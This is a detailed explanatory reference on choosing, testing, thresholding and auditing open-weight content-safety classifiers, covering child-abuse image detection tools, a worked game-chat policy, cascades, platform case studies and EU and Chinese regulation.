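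Closed classifiers can create the same problem. François, Mitchell and colleagues count fewer than five commercially available classifiers for detecting previously unseen images of child sexual abuse. Two of them, one from the child-safety organisation Thorn and one from Google, make up the overwhelming majority of the outside classifiers that platforms disclose using. A weakness in either would affect many platforms, most of which couldn't examine the weights to look for it.

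With open weights, a developer can at least run two classifiers on the same golden set and count the violations that both miss. This count is more useful than the two separate scores, although wrong labels can inflate it.

Counting shared misses helps one service choose a better pair of filters, but a message that gets past a popular classifier on one website will still probably get past it on many others.

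### Old versions, altered copies and badges

An unchanged classifier can become less useful as the products around it change. The Columbia proceedings list this among the main difficulties for developers and give an example from medicine. Doctors increasingly use speech-to-text tools to transcribe consultations, and researchers have found invented treatments and racial commentary in the transcripts. A classifier trained to spot bomb-making and hate speech in chats might catch some of the commentary, but it isn't trained to flag a treatment that the doctor never mentioned.

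The provider of a hosted model can move every customer to a newer version at once, but an old downloaded copy stays in use until its operator replaces it.

Altered copies are another risk, even when the changes aren't malicious. People often quantise a model to run it on cheaper hardware. When da Cruz Filho and colleagues quantised their small generative classifier, its average F1 across the categories fell from 0.50 to 0.47. The Apache licence requires anyone who passes on a changed version to mark the files they changed, but not to test the result. Someone who downloads the quantised copy may reasonably but wrongly assume that the original's scores still apply.

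Endorsements can also give false comfort. ROOST's review software, Coop, is recognised as a "Digital Public Good", according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). That recognition applies to the software and doesn't measure the accuracy of any classifier a platform connects to it. A company could truthfully advertise that it uses a recognised open safety tool without having measured how much harm its classifiers miss.

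Closed tools can lead to the same mistake, and users have fewer ways to correct it. François, Mitchell and colleagues report from experience that organisations routinely abandon child-safety tools because they can't evaluate them. Organisations that use the tools anyway have to trust the seller.

Coop shows a model card for each outside classifier that a platform connects. The card describes what the model is for, how well it works and where it fails. If the developer hasn't supplied some of this information, Coop leaves those fields empty so that administrators can see what is missing. This doesn't reveal information that has gone out of date.

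### Images that nobody can lawfully share

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal to possess in most countries, so developers can't publish their training images and outside researchers can't build their own test sets.

Platforms look for child sexual abuse images in two main ways. Hash matching compares images with fingerprints of ones that investigators have already verified. It can't identify new images, so for those platforms need classifiers, which estimate whether a picture shows abuse. Some developers train classifiers on verified abuse images with the help of an authorised body. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which avoids handling illegal images but can miss abuse when the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit. François, Mitchell and colleagues say a safety engineer choosing a tool usually can't find out which method it uses.

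OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced the release of an image classifier for this purpose on November 16, 2026. OpenAI also published an unusually detailed account of the classifier's performance. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) helped OpenAI train and test it on images from past cases under controlled access. The classifier gives a separate signal when an image may be AI-generated.

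The classifier is free but not open-weight. Organisations apply to use it through OpenAI's API, and OpenAI has not announced a release of the weights. ROOST says applicants must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, as they must for other free tools of this kind. Coop offers both functions for free, so a small platform can meet the condition without buying software, though it still needs people to review the images.

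OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Precision would roughly double, because about half as many flags would include about the same number of correct ones. Reviewers would therefore see far fewer innocent people's pictures. The comparison doesn't show how much abuse both tools miss.

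Three early users reported figures that measure different things. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which measures precision. SafetyKit found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which measures recall on one kind of content. At invideo AI, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban, but that figure also depends on the company's rules for bans.

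OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, which ROOST describes as the first for any classifier of this kind. The card reports results by estimated age, race and sex. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

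Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the gap matters for real children only if the test images resemble real images, and that American racial categories are a crude proxy for appearance. They credit OpenAI for disclosing the gap and say it should now investigate the cause and show improvement. Two of them, François and Juliet Shen, work for ROOST, which has OpenAI as a founding partner and connected the classifier to Coop, so their praise isn't independent.

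The card also reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children and notes that OpenAI hasn't tested the classifier on video. Because other developers haven't published similar cards, nobody can tell whether their tools do better. François, Mitchell and colleagues had described this problem in April as a "tragedy of first movers", in which the first company to publish imperfect figures has no rivals' figures to compare them with. OpenAI now risks looking worse than companies that have disclosed nothing.

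The usual case for releasing weights is weaker for this classifier. Outsiders still couldn't lawfully test how much abuse it misses, while people who trade in abuse images could check in private which ones it would fail to flag. But open weights would have let outsiders test for false alarms, using family holiday photographs or medical pictures that are legal to hold. Under the present arrangement, a researcher who has no platform and no reporting process may not qualify for access. That loss matters because a false accusation of this crime can do someone great harm.

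### Arrangements between open and closed

OpenAI's vetted service is one of several ways to share a classifier without publishing everything. Thorn sells a self-hosted version of its Safer software, and Thorn's *Proactive Solution for CSE and CSAM Detection* says that customers who choose it share only limited data. These customers can keep their users' images mostly on their own machines, and Thorn doesn't have to release the software to the public.

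OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, lists Safer and Google's Content Safety API, which ranks images and videos by how urgently a person should review them. The guide also recommends fingerprint lists from NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. The foundation offers eligible small businesses a matching service that takes little technical skill to set up.

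Openly released tools can address part of the problem. *Qwen3-CSAM-Guard-0.6b-v1*, a downloadable classifier from a developer who goes by urtho, flags written requests for an image generator to create child sexual abuse material. It can stop a request before the generator produces anything, and because it reads only text, developers can test it without handling abuse images. It can't examine uploaded pictures.

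| Arrangement | Example | Where users' content goes | Who can test the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | urtho's text classifier | It can stay on the operator's machines | Anyone with lawful test data |
| Self-hosted product | Thorn's Safer | Mostly stays with the customer | Mainly customers |
| Vetted hosted service | OpenAI's image classifier | To OpenAI | Approved organisations, mainly on their own traffic |
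| Closed evaluation server | Proposed by François, Mitchell and colleagues | No user content involved | The body that holds the test images, which returns the results |

Under the last arrangement, a trusted body such as NCMEC would keep a set of verified images on a secure server. Developers would submit their classifiers without seeing the images, and the server would return error rates in a standard format for different kinds of content and different groups of children. Hospitals and researchers already use similar arrangements for medical records.

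This could work for both open and closed classifiers, although a company that offers only a hosted service would have to place a copy of its model on the server. It would also produce results to compare with OpenAI's 61.3%. Platforms could learn little from these results about their own false alarms, so each would still have to measure those itself.

Public testing in this area has a precedent. The British government paid for five prototype tools meant to protect children on encrypted messaging services and asked the research centre REPHRAIN to evaluate them. REPHRAIN's *Evaluation Report* describes the evaluation as the first independent, public one of its kind that the centre knows of.

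On 10 November 2026, six days before OpenAI's release, ROOST began studying how accurately existing tools detect abuse material. Rebecca Portnoff, its first scientific fellow, is leading the study, which is meant to find performance gaps and produce a practical guide to evaluating the tools. ROOST calls the research independent, but OpenAI is one of its founding partners. If the study covers OpenAI's classifier, publishing the test method along with the scores would help outsiders judge whether ROOST evaluated it fairly.

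## How should a developer choose, set up and maintain one?

A developer should write the rule and collect test examples before choosing a classifier. Published scores can help narrow the choices, but they mostly measure how well a classifier applies a different rule to messages from different users. The developer can also reuse the rule and the examples when a better model appears. The steps below use the example of a hypothetical online game that has a chat for players of all ages and a rule against threats.

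### Write the policy

Suppose the game's rule reads:

> Players should generally avoid threatening or overly aggressive language.

A moderator who plays the game could work with this. A classifier would have to guess whether "I'll kill you next round" breaks the rule, and the word "generally" allows either answer. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which the company prepared with ROOST, advises against words such as "generally" and "usually". It recommends four parts: instructions for how to answer, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the rule, and short examples near the boundary. It also suggests a route to human review for ambiguous cases, and a statement of which rule wins when two conflict. The game's rule could become:

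> **Instructions.** Decide whether the message threatens a real person. Return one digit and nothing else: 1 if it violates this policy, 0 if it doesn't, or 2 if a moderator must decide.
>
> **Definitions.** A threat is a statement that the writer, or a friend of the writer, will physically hurt someone. A character in the game is not a real person.
>
> **Violates (1).** The message threatens another player or a player's family, or it hints at violence and mentions where someone lives or goes to school, even as a joke.
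>
> **Does not violate (0).** The message describes a plan to attack a character, insults someone without a threat, or reports somebody else's threat.
>
> **Moderator decides (2).** The message could mean either the player or the character.
>
> **Priority.** If both 1 and 0 apply, return 1.
>
> **Examples.** "I'll kill you next round": 0. "I know your school, watch your back": 1. "He said he'd break my arm": 0. "You're dead tomorrow": 2.

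The priority line determines the label for a message such as "He said he'd break my arm, so I'll break his", which both reports a threat and makes one.

OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early testing suggests that 400 to 600 works best. The game's policy is about 200 tokens long, so it has room for more examples and the players' slang. The range is a starting point, and OpenAI's own sample policy on spam probably exceeds it. That sample tells the model to lower the severity by one level when a case is unclear, but its levels are 0, 2, 3 and 4, so there is no level 1 for an unclear case at level 2.

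A game developer can put several policies in one prompt, though OpenAI found that each extra policy slightly reduces accuracy. The answer format should suit the person or system that acts on it. A single digit is enough for automatic blocking, a category code helps to send cases to the right team, and a sentence of explanation may help a moderator find the relevant clause.

Other classifiers need the policy in a different form. For Shieldstral, the developer would ask "Does this message threaten to hurt a real person?" and put the definitions and exceptions in the instruction. Ponak reports in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that Shieldstral did better in ROOST's tests with detailed, explicit policies than with terse ones, so the question alone probably won't be enough.

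Before involving any model, two people should separately apply the policy to the same 20 or so messages. If they often disagree, the policy needs more work.

### Build a golden set

A few examples can expose an unclear rule. ROOST's *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?* (2026) invited people to bring rules on one topic and three to five examples to an online workshop, to see where several open models disagreed with the participants and with one another. The session required no machine-learning background and set aside 25 minutes for the tests.

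Five examples are too few to measure an error rate, however. A recall of 70% measured on 20 violations has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. With 200 violations, the margin falls to about 6 points. The test set needs even more harmless messages. A classifier that flags none of 300 harmless messages could still have a false positive rate as high as 1%, which would mean about 10,000 false alarms a day on a service that handles a million harmless messages a day. If it flagged none of 3,000, that upper limit would fall to about 0.1%.

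Harmless messages are easy to collect by having people check a random sample of the chat. Violations are rarer, so developers have to find them through players' reports, past moderation decisions and searches for known slang. Players' reports are especially valuable because a set drawn only from what an old filter caught will leave out whatever that filter missed.

The set also needs harmless messages that look bad. In 1996, people in the English town of Scunthorpe couldn't sign up for AOL because a profanity filter found an obscenity inside the town's name (retold in Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*). For the game, these messages would include talk of killing characters, players' odd surnames, and jokes in every language the players use.

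At least two people should label each message without seeing each other's answers. When they disagree, they can clarify the policy or label the message for review by a moderator. The developer should also reserve some of the labeled messages for the final test. If the developer edits the policy until the classifier gets every example right, those examples can't show how well it will do on new messages. A much lower score on the reserved messages suggests that the policy was fitted too closely to the others.

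### Make a shortlist

Some requirements rule out a classifier before anyone runs it.

| Requirement | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Who may use it, and for what | Llama Guard 4's terms appear to exclude developers based in the EU |
| Language | Error rates in the users' languages | The smaller HaloGuard flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages |
| Media | Text, images or both | CoPE-B's text weights are public, but its multimodal version is only for subscribers |
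| Hardware | Memory, and speed at the busiest time | Shieldstral runs on one consumer graphics card, or on a CPU if there is little traffic |
| Task | User messages, model replies or agents' actions | HaloGuard judges only users' prompts |

Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak's guide, which ROOST published with the moderation company Musubi, lists four questions about each remaining model: how accurate it is on the developer's own policy, what it costs at the developer's scale, how fast it is, and how easily the developer can steer it when the policy changes.

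Speed matters most for the game, because players expect messages to appear at once. Ponak and colleagues say that generative models take seconds per check. For live chat, they recommend "decision models", which score predefined answers without writing a response. One of these is Musubi's own 1.7-billion-parameter PolicyLM, so the company has an interest in this advice. But the speed advantage applies to any classifier that answers in one pass.

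The number of rules also affects how much compute is needed. A game with six rules would need six Shieldstral passes per message, while PolicyLM scores several categories in one pass. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) describes another open-weight model that answers many policy questions at once. For a prompt of a given length, it needs roughly the same compute however many questions it answers, but each added rule makes the prompt longer, which adds a little compute.

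OpenAI recommends a reasoning model when a harm is new or changing, when it is too subtle for a small classifier, when the developer has few examples, or when a good explanation matters more than speed. A team that already has thousands of labelled examples should consider training a small classifier on them instead.

If no candidate meets every requirement, the developer may need one classifier for text and another for images. Ponak warns that this means encoding the same policy more than once, and the versions can drift apart.

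### Test the candidates on your own data

The developer should run each candidate on the same golden set and save the scores as well as the verdicts, since later steps can reuse them. The developer should also test the current word list or filter, because a new classifier that barely improves on it may not be worth running. *Using Octonous as an AI Safety Engineer* describes any-guardrail, an open-source package that can make it easier to switch between classifiers by giving them a standard output format.

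A classifier can score well without following the policy. As Ponak points out, a model's built-in judgement may happen to match the developer's rules, and the model will then fail when a custom rule departs from that judgement. One way to check is to change a rule and rerun the test. Suppose the game opens a server for young children and bans all talk of killing there. "I'll kill you next round" should now get a 1. If it still gets a 0, the classifier is probably relying on what it learned in training, and editing the policy won't give the developer much control.

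A developer should read the errors as well as count them, to see whether they cluster. If ten false alarms are all on messages in Tagalog, the classifier isn't ready for players in the Philippines, whereas ten spread over ten topics are a nuisance.

### Set the threshold from the cost of each mistake

Many tools use 0.5 as the threshold for turning a score into a decision. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) warn against accepting this number untested. In their hypothetical example, a model scores every failure 0.40 and everything else 0.10, so it would be perfect at a threshold of 0.30 but catch no failures at 0.5. Their experiment used logs from an apartment-leasing agent, not unsafe messages, but thresholds work the same way for both.

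The right threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In this example, the invented classifier from the start of this reference checks 10,000 messages, 100 of which break the rule. In the last three columns of the table, each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss counts as 10, 50 or 200.

| Threshold | Violations missed | Harmless flagged | Cost if a miss counts 10 | Cost if a miss counts 50 | Cost if a miss counts 200 |
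|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 2,475 | 2,575 | 2,975 | 4,475 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 990 | 1,290 | 2,490 | 6,990 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 248 | 798 | 2,998 | 11,248 |

The best threshold is 0.8 if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, 0.5 if it is 50 times as bad, and 0.3 if it is 200 times as bad. It changes at ratios of about 30 and 74, so a rough estimate is often enough. The team can estimate the ratio by asking how many harmless messages it would block to stop one violation. The answer might be 10 for a crude insult and well over 200 for an adult trying to meet a child, so the rules against them need separate thresholds.

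In theory, if the scores are well calibrated and a miss is λ times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should flag any message that scores above 1 / (1 + λ). If λ is 50, that threshold is about 0.02. In the table, however, a threshold of 0.5 works best because the invented scores are far too high for a service where violations are this rare. Only about 7% of the messages that score above 0.5 break the rule. It is safer to choose a threshold by counting mistakes and adjusting for how common violations are than to rely on the formula.

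Husain and Saha also suggest setting minimum requirements first. For automatic alerts, they want at least 80% precision and 80% recall, which only three of the six models they tested could reach. If no threshold qualifies, they would report that instead of lowering the minimums. The same minimums would be very hard to meet for the game if one message in a thousand were harmful. In a million messages, a classifier that caught 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones could raise at most 200 false alarms, a false positive rate of 0.02%.

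A threshold chosen on a set of examples will perform better on those examples than on new ones. To correct for this, Husain and Saha divide the data into five parts, choose the threshold on four, measure the results on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. If the best threshold changes a lot from one round to the next, the set is too small.

gpt-oss-safeguard writes a verdict instead of returning a score, so its users mostly adjust the balance by rewording the policy.

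### Add a second stage if one isn't enough

Suppose the game gets a million messages a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and its classifier flags 905 harmful messages and 42,957 harmless ones, as in the earlier HaloGuard example. In a cascade, these 43,862 messages go to a slower model. Assume that this model catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and that the two stages make their mistakes independently. The numbers are then:

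905 × 0.95 ≈ 860 harmful messages flagged

42,957 × 0.05 ≈ 2,148 harmless messages flagged

860 / (860 + 2,148) ≈ 29% precision

Total misses rise from 95 to 140 because the second model wrongly clears about 45 harmful messages that the first had caught. The table compares this cascade with three alternatives. The last row uses a hypothetical first stage that catches 99% of harmful messages and flags 15% of harmless ones.

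| Arrangement | Messages the slow model reads | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision | Harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 0 | 905 | 42,957 | 2% | 95 |
| Slow model alone | 1,000,000 | 950 | 49,950 | 2% | 50 |
| Cascade | 43,862 | 860 | 2,148 | 29% | 140 |
| Cascade with a more sensitive first stage | 150,840 | About 940 | About 7,490 | 11% | About 60 |

On its own, the slow model is no more precise than the fast one. The cascade is more precise because a harmless message causes a false alarm only if both models wrongly flag it, which is rare if their errors are independent, as assumed here. Real models are likely to wrongly flag many of the same messages, such as "I'll kill you next round". If the slow model wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless messages it received instead of 5%, there would be about 8,590 false alarms and precision would fall to 9%.

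Correlated errors could slightly reduce the number of misses. The harmful messages that the first stage catches are probably the more obvious ones, so the second stage may catch more than 95% of them. But the second stage can't catch the 95 harmful messages it never receives, so the first stage needs high recall.

OpenAI makes its first stage's job easier by having it only pick out content on a subject such as biology. Safety Reasoner then applies the policy to that content. The game's first stage could likewise pick out any mention of violence. The slower stage can still use a lot of computing power, as OpenAI's figure of up to 16% of the total in some launches suggests.

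Smaller companies are trying similar arrangements. Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026*, an account of a child-safety hackathon, describes a track that used OpenAI's hosted Moderation API as a quick filter and gpt-oss-safeguard for riskier material. Eleven companies took part, and most focused on gpt-oss-safeguard.

A forum with a few thousand posts a day may be better off sending them all to the slower model, which avoids the first stage's misses and leaves less software to maintain. A larger service can check what share of the first stage's flags the second stage clears. If the second stage clears almost none, it adds delay for little benefit. Reviewing a sample of the posts the first stage let through will show whether that stage is missing too much.

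### Decide what a flag triggers

A flag can trigger a warning, a delay, a block, a suspension or a human review, and the choice should depend on the classifier's confidence and how hard the action is to undo. OpenAI's sample spam policy rejects both ordinary spam and fraud, and also escalates fraud. Coop's rules can act automatically or send an item to a review queue, according to ROOST's *User Guide*. The game might automatically hold messages with very high scores, deliver borderline ones while a moderator checks them, and require a person to approve any permanent ban.

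The number of flagged messages should not exceed what the moderators can review. In the first cascade, reading the 3,008 messages flagged each day would take about 25 hours at 30 seconds each, or just over three eight-hour shifts. A queue that grows every week is a problem because moderators under pressure may start approving whatever the classifier recommends.

The developer also has to decide whether each check should let messages through (fail open) or block them (fail closed) when a classifier is down or slow. If the cascade's second stage failed for an hour, about 1,830 messages would be waiting for it. Failing closed would block roughly 1,790 harmless messages, while failing open would deliver about 38 harmful ones. Blocking is probably right for a private message from a stranger to a child, but the game could deliver chat between adult friends and check it later.

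A failure of the first stage is harder to handle, because sending everything straight to the slow model would give it nearly 23 times its usual load, and it would probably fail too. A simple word list or a small backup classifier could cover the gap, with a known loss of accuracy. Before launch, the team should switch off each stage to confirm that the software responds as they chose.

### Delay and running cost

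If the fast model takes 30 milliseconds and the slow one takes five seconds, more than 95% of messages would appear almost immediately and the rest would wait five seconds. The average delay would be about 250 milliseconds, but no message would have a delay close to that. Most of the players whose messages were held up would have done nothing wrong.

OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user doesn't wait for the verdict and the company can step in later if the content proves unsafe. This works well for a scam link, which the game could remove before most players click on it. It works less well for a threat, because the target may already have read it.

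Capacity has to cover peak traffic. Osprey handles 45 million events a day at Bluesky, an average of about 520 a second, but peaks exceed 5,900 a second. Hardware sized for the average would provide less than a tenth of the capacity needed at the peak.

According to Ponak, the cost of each call depends on the size of the model and how much it writes per decision. A reasoning model might read a 500-token policy and a 50-token message, then write 300 tokens of reasoning. At a million messages a day, that comes to 850 million tokens. In the first cascade, the slow model would process only about 37 million. A cheaper classifier can also let teams check more messages, because those that can't afford to check everything often check only a sample.

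### Keep records and hear appeals

For each action, the record should include the policy and model versions, the score, the threshold, the action taken and any reviewer's decision. Without the version numbers, nobody can work out why the same message passed in March and failed in April.

Players should be able to see which rule the game applied and appeal the decision, preferably to someone who didn't make it. Successful appeals also provide harmless messages that are hard to classify, which the golden set tends to lack. But the share of appeals that succeed isn't the false positive rate, because many players won't bother to appeal over one lost message and some who broke the rule will appeal anyway.

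Appeals reveal almost nothing about messages the classifier should have blocked but didn't, so the team still needs players' reports and a regular random sample of messages that passed. If a service gets no appeals, the team should check that the appeal button works before taking that as a good sign.

### Retest after every change

A new model, a quantised copy of the current one, a reworded policy, a different threshold or an update to the software that runs the model can change the verdicts. An update to the governance framework does not change the model's output, but it can change how the service interprets that output and what it does next. The developer should therefore keep a copy of the exact weights in use, change one thing at a time and rerun the golden set before each release.

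A new version might correct 30 wrong verdicts and introduce 30 others, leaving recall and the false positive rate unchanged. Listing every message whose verdict changed would show whether the new mistakes fall on one language or one group of players.

OpenAI's guide suggests testing alternative definitions against each other in live use. This is reasonable for spam, but with threats to children it would leave some users with the weaker rule. Developers can avoid that problem by running the new version in the background, where it records verdicts without acting on them. Coop's permissions support such trials. ROOST's *User Guide* says analysts can create draft and background rules but can't edit live ones.

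Some changes happen without a release. Players invent slang, a new game mode brings new vocabulary, and attackers learn what gets through. A sudden rise or fall in the share of messages flagged is often the first sign, but either the players or the classifier could have changed. To find out which, people have to label a fresh sample, and they should then add those messages to the golden set.

### What happened at Bluesky and Kyodo

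ROOST, which has an interest in making its tools look good, has published accounts of two platforms that use them. Neither account measures how accurately an open-weight classifier works in live use.

The social network Bluesky grew from about 15 million users in November 2024 to about 39 million in September 2025. Its old rules engine was written in a programming language that its safety analysts didn't use, so they needed an engineer for every change. Chang reports in *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* that analysts can now write rules themselves and produce 22 a month, up from 13. One rule, about 20 lines long, labels a new account as a spammer if it comes from a country on a "high risk" list and uses a web domain known for T-shirt spam.

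Chang estimates that Osprey saves more than $70,000 a year in data storage, a reduction of about 70%, which implies an earlier bill of around $100,000. The estimate doesn't include staff time. ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0* reports a higher volume, more than 50 million events a day in production environments such as Bluesky. These figures show that the software can handle a large platform and that analysts can respond to new abuse faster. They don't show how many of the 100,000 or more daily enforcement actions were correct, and more rules don't necessarily mean less spam.

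Kyodo is much smaller. Its users have sent more than 700 million messages in two years, or about a million a day. According to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026), the company spends $260 a month on servers and databases to run Coop, 60% less than the alternatives. This excludes the pay of its six reviewers. In one week the team reviewed about 5,600 cases, or 800 a day, around a quarter of what the first cascade above would send them.

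Kyodo's old system couldn't sort cases into queues, and staff had to file every report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children by hand. With Coop, they filed 19 reports in under two weeks. ROOST says the threats in these reports would otherwise have gone undetected, but it doesn't explain how it knows, and Kyodo was already finding and reporting some cases with its old system.

The move took only a few days, but Kyodo struggled with incomplete documentation at first and relied on volunteers in ROOST's community to fix errors and reduce storage. A team without that help should allow more time.

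ROOST also says that all of Kyodo's safety data stays within Kyodo's own systems, but its diagram of the setup shows Coop sending content to OpenAI's Moderation API, a hosted service. A company that chose Coop for privacy would have to replace that check with a classifier that it runs, tests and maintains on its own machines.

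## How can regulators and public bodies use them?

Regulators can use open safety classifiers to estimate how often a chatbot breaks a rule, and public bodies can release classifiers for languages that companies neglect. Writing a particular classifier into law is riskier, because classifiers quickly become outdated and companies learn to pass known tests. The main European and Chinese rules on AI models mention filters as a safeguard but don't name a particular classifier or require an open one.

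### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. They must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page exempts open releases from the first two duties if the licence lets people use, change and pass on the model, and the provider publishes the weights and information on architecture and usage. Apache 2.0 should qualify, but Meta's Llama 4 licence probably doesn't because it limits use. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models.

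Most safety classifiers probably face few of these duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a general-purpose model as one that took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images or video. A classifier that answers only "yes" or "no" hardly fits that description, even if its developer started from a model that does. Fine-tuning rarely changes who is responsible either. According to *Navigating the AI Act*, a guide from the accountancy firm BDO, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider after using more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^23 operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10^22. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples of 500 tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^18 operations, roughly 1/14,000 of that threshold.

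Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties, and can show that they meet them by signing a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), concerns only a small number of companies. The chapter requires signatories to adopt "appropriate" safeguards that can withstand attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning. It lists filtering inputs and outputs and offering safety tools to others as examples, so a company could comply without doing either. The safeguards must also suit the way the company releases the model. A developer of downloadable weights would struggle to argue that an output filter is robust, because any user can run the model without it.

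According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the duties began in August 2025, the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, and providers of models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's AI Office can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Chinese business reporter 高 (2026) writes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, companies that build on a model and whistleblowers.

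Since August, the Act has also required chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but the EU has postponed the rules for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent took effect this month and is listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Developers of image generators will probably want filters to comply, though the Commission's summary doesn't prescribe any.

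### What China's standard asks for

China's rules are much more specific. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, requires providers of public generative AI services to use "keywords, classification models, and other means" to check what users type. Providers must warn users that they can be suspended for repeatedly entering illegal or "unhealthy" content. They must also filter all training data, but may choose among keywords, classifiers, human spot checks and other methods.

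An appendix gives reference methods for assessing a service. Its list of 31 risks includes discrimination, privacy violations and inciting people to overthrow the socialist system.

| Item | What the reference methods specify |
|---|---|
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries, updated weekly |
| Classification models | Cover all 31 risks |
| Safety of answers | At least 90% acceptable on 1,000 or more test questions |
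| Questions the model should refuse | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | Refuses at most 5% |

The rule in the last row limits excessive refusals, which few safety rules do. Its test questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history, religion and health, so a provider can't pass by refusing every question about politics.

The "T" in the standard's number, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended, not compulsory. But regulators use it when they register and test services, so a company that wants approval has good reason to follow it. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete fiercely.

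### Companion chatbots and online safety

Laws that protect particular users also tend to require a result or a procedure without specifying which tool to use. California's Senate Bill 243, passed in 2025, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and referring users to crisis services, and to publish details of it. A company could use a classifier such as Mila's as part of the protocol, but the law doesn't require one.

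Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a service to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse material. The technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy to be accredited, but the Act doesn't require it to be open.

### Auditing a chatbot

The EU's unit for evaluating models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They can read only a tiny fraction of what chatbots write, but a classifier can check millions of answers. If its weights are open, a regulator can run it without sending a company's logs to anyone else and can keep the same version for years. The company can also rerun the test if it disputes the result.

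Suppose a regulator collects 10,000 of a chatbot's answers, and an output classifier flags 7% of them. The classifier has a recall of 90.5% and a false positive rate of 4.3%, the rates that the smaller HaloGuard achieved on prompts. The 7% includes false alarms and leaves out misses, so it isn't the share of answers that break the rule. If that share is π, then

share flagged = π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate

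Solving for π gives

π = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

π = (0.07 − 0.043) / (0.905 − 0.043) ≈ 3.1%

About 313 of the 10,000 answers therefore break the rule. The classifier flagged about 283 of those and 417 acceptable ones. If a regulator fined the company for every flagged answer, about 60% of the fines would be for acceptable answers.

If the classifier flagged only 4% of the answers, the formula would give a negative share, which is impossible. The chatbot might be very safe, or the classifier might raise fewer false alarms on it than expected. The regulator cannot use this formula to estimate the true rate when the result is below 4.3%.

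The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed error rates. In every row below, the classifier flags 7% of answers.

| Recall | False positive rate | Estimated share that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 90.5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| 61.3% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| 90.5% | 3% | 4.6% |
| 90.5% | 6% | 1.2% |
| 90.5% | 22.1% | No meaningful estimate |

The 61.3% in the second row is the low recall that Rodriguez and colleagues highlighted for OpenAI's image classifier on abuse images tagged as Black. An audit that used one recall for everyone would underestimate harm to the group with the lowest recall. The last row uses HaloGuard's false positive rate on English prompts in its makers' multilingual test. A regulator has to measure these rates on answers like the ones it is auditing rather than take them from a published benchmark.

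That takes a lot of labelling. If the regulator measured the 4.3% on 500 acceptable answers, its margin of error would be about 1.8 percentage points. That uncertainty alone would put the true share between about 1% and 5%. People who read 1,000 randomly chosen answers would get a better estimate, with a margin of about 1.1 points, and wouldn't need a classifier.

The classifier is more useful for choosing which answers people read. If reviewers read 500 flagged answers and 500 unflagged ones, and weight the results by the size of each group, the margin of error falls to about 0.6 points with no extra reading. They also find about 200 confirmed violations to show the company, compared with about 31 from the random sample.

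China's standard has assessors use both automated and human checks, and at least 90% of answers must pass both. The choice of classifier can therefore affect whether a service passes. With the classifier in this example, the flagged share reaches 10% when about 6.6% of answers are unsafe. With ShieldGemma's error rates in Hu's test, it reaches 10% only when about 13.5% are unsafe. The human check should catch a service that passes the automated check with more than 10% unsafe answers. But because answers must pass both checks, a safe service could still fail because of the classifier's false alarms.

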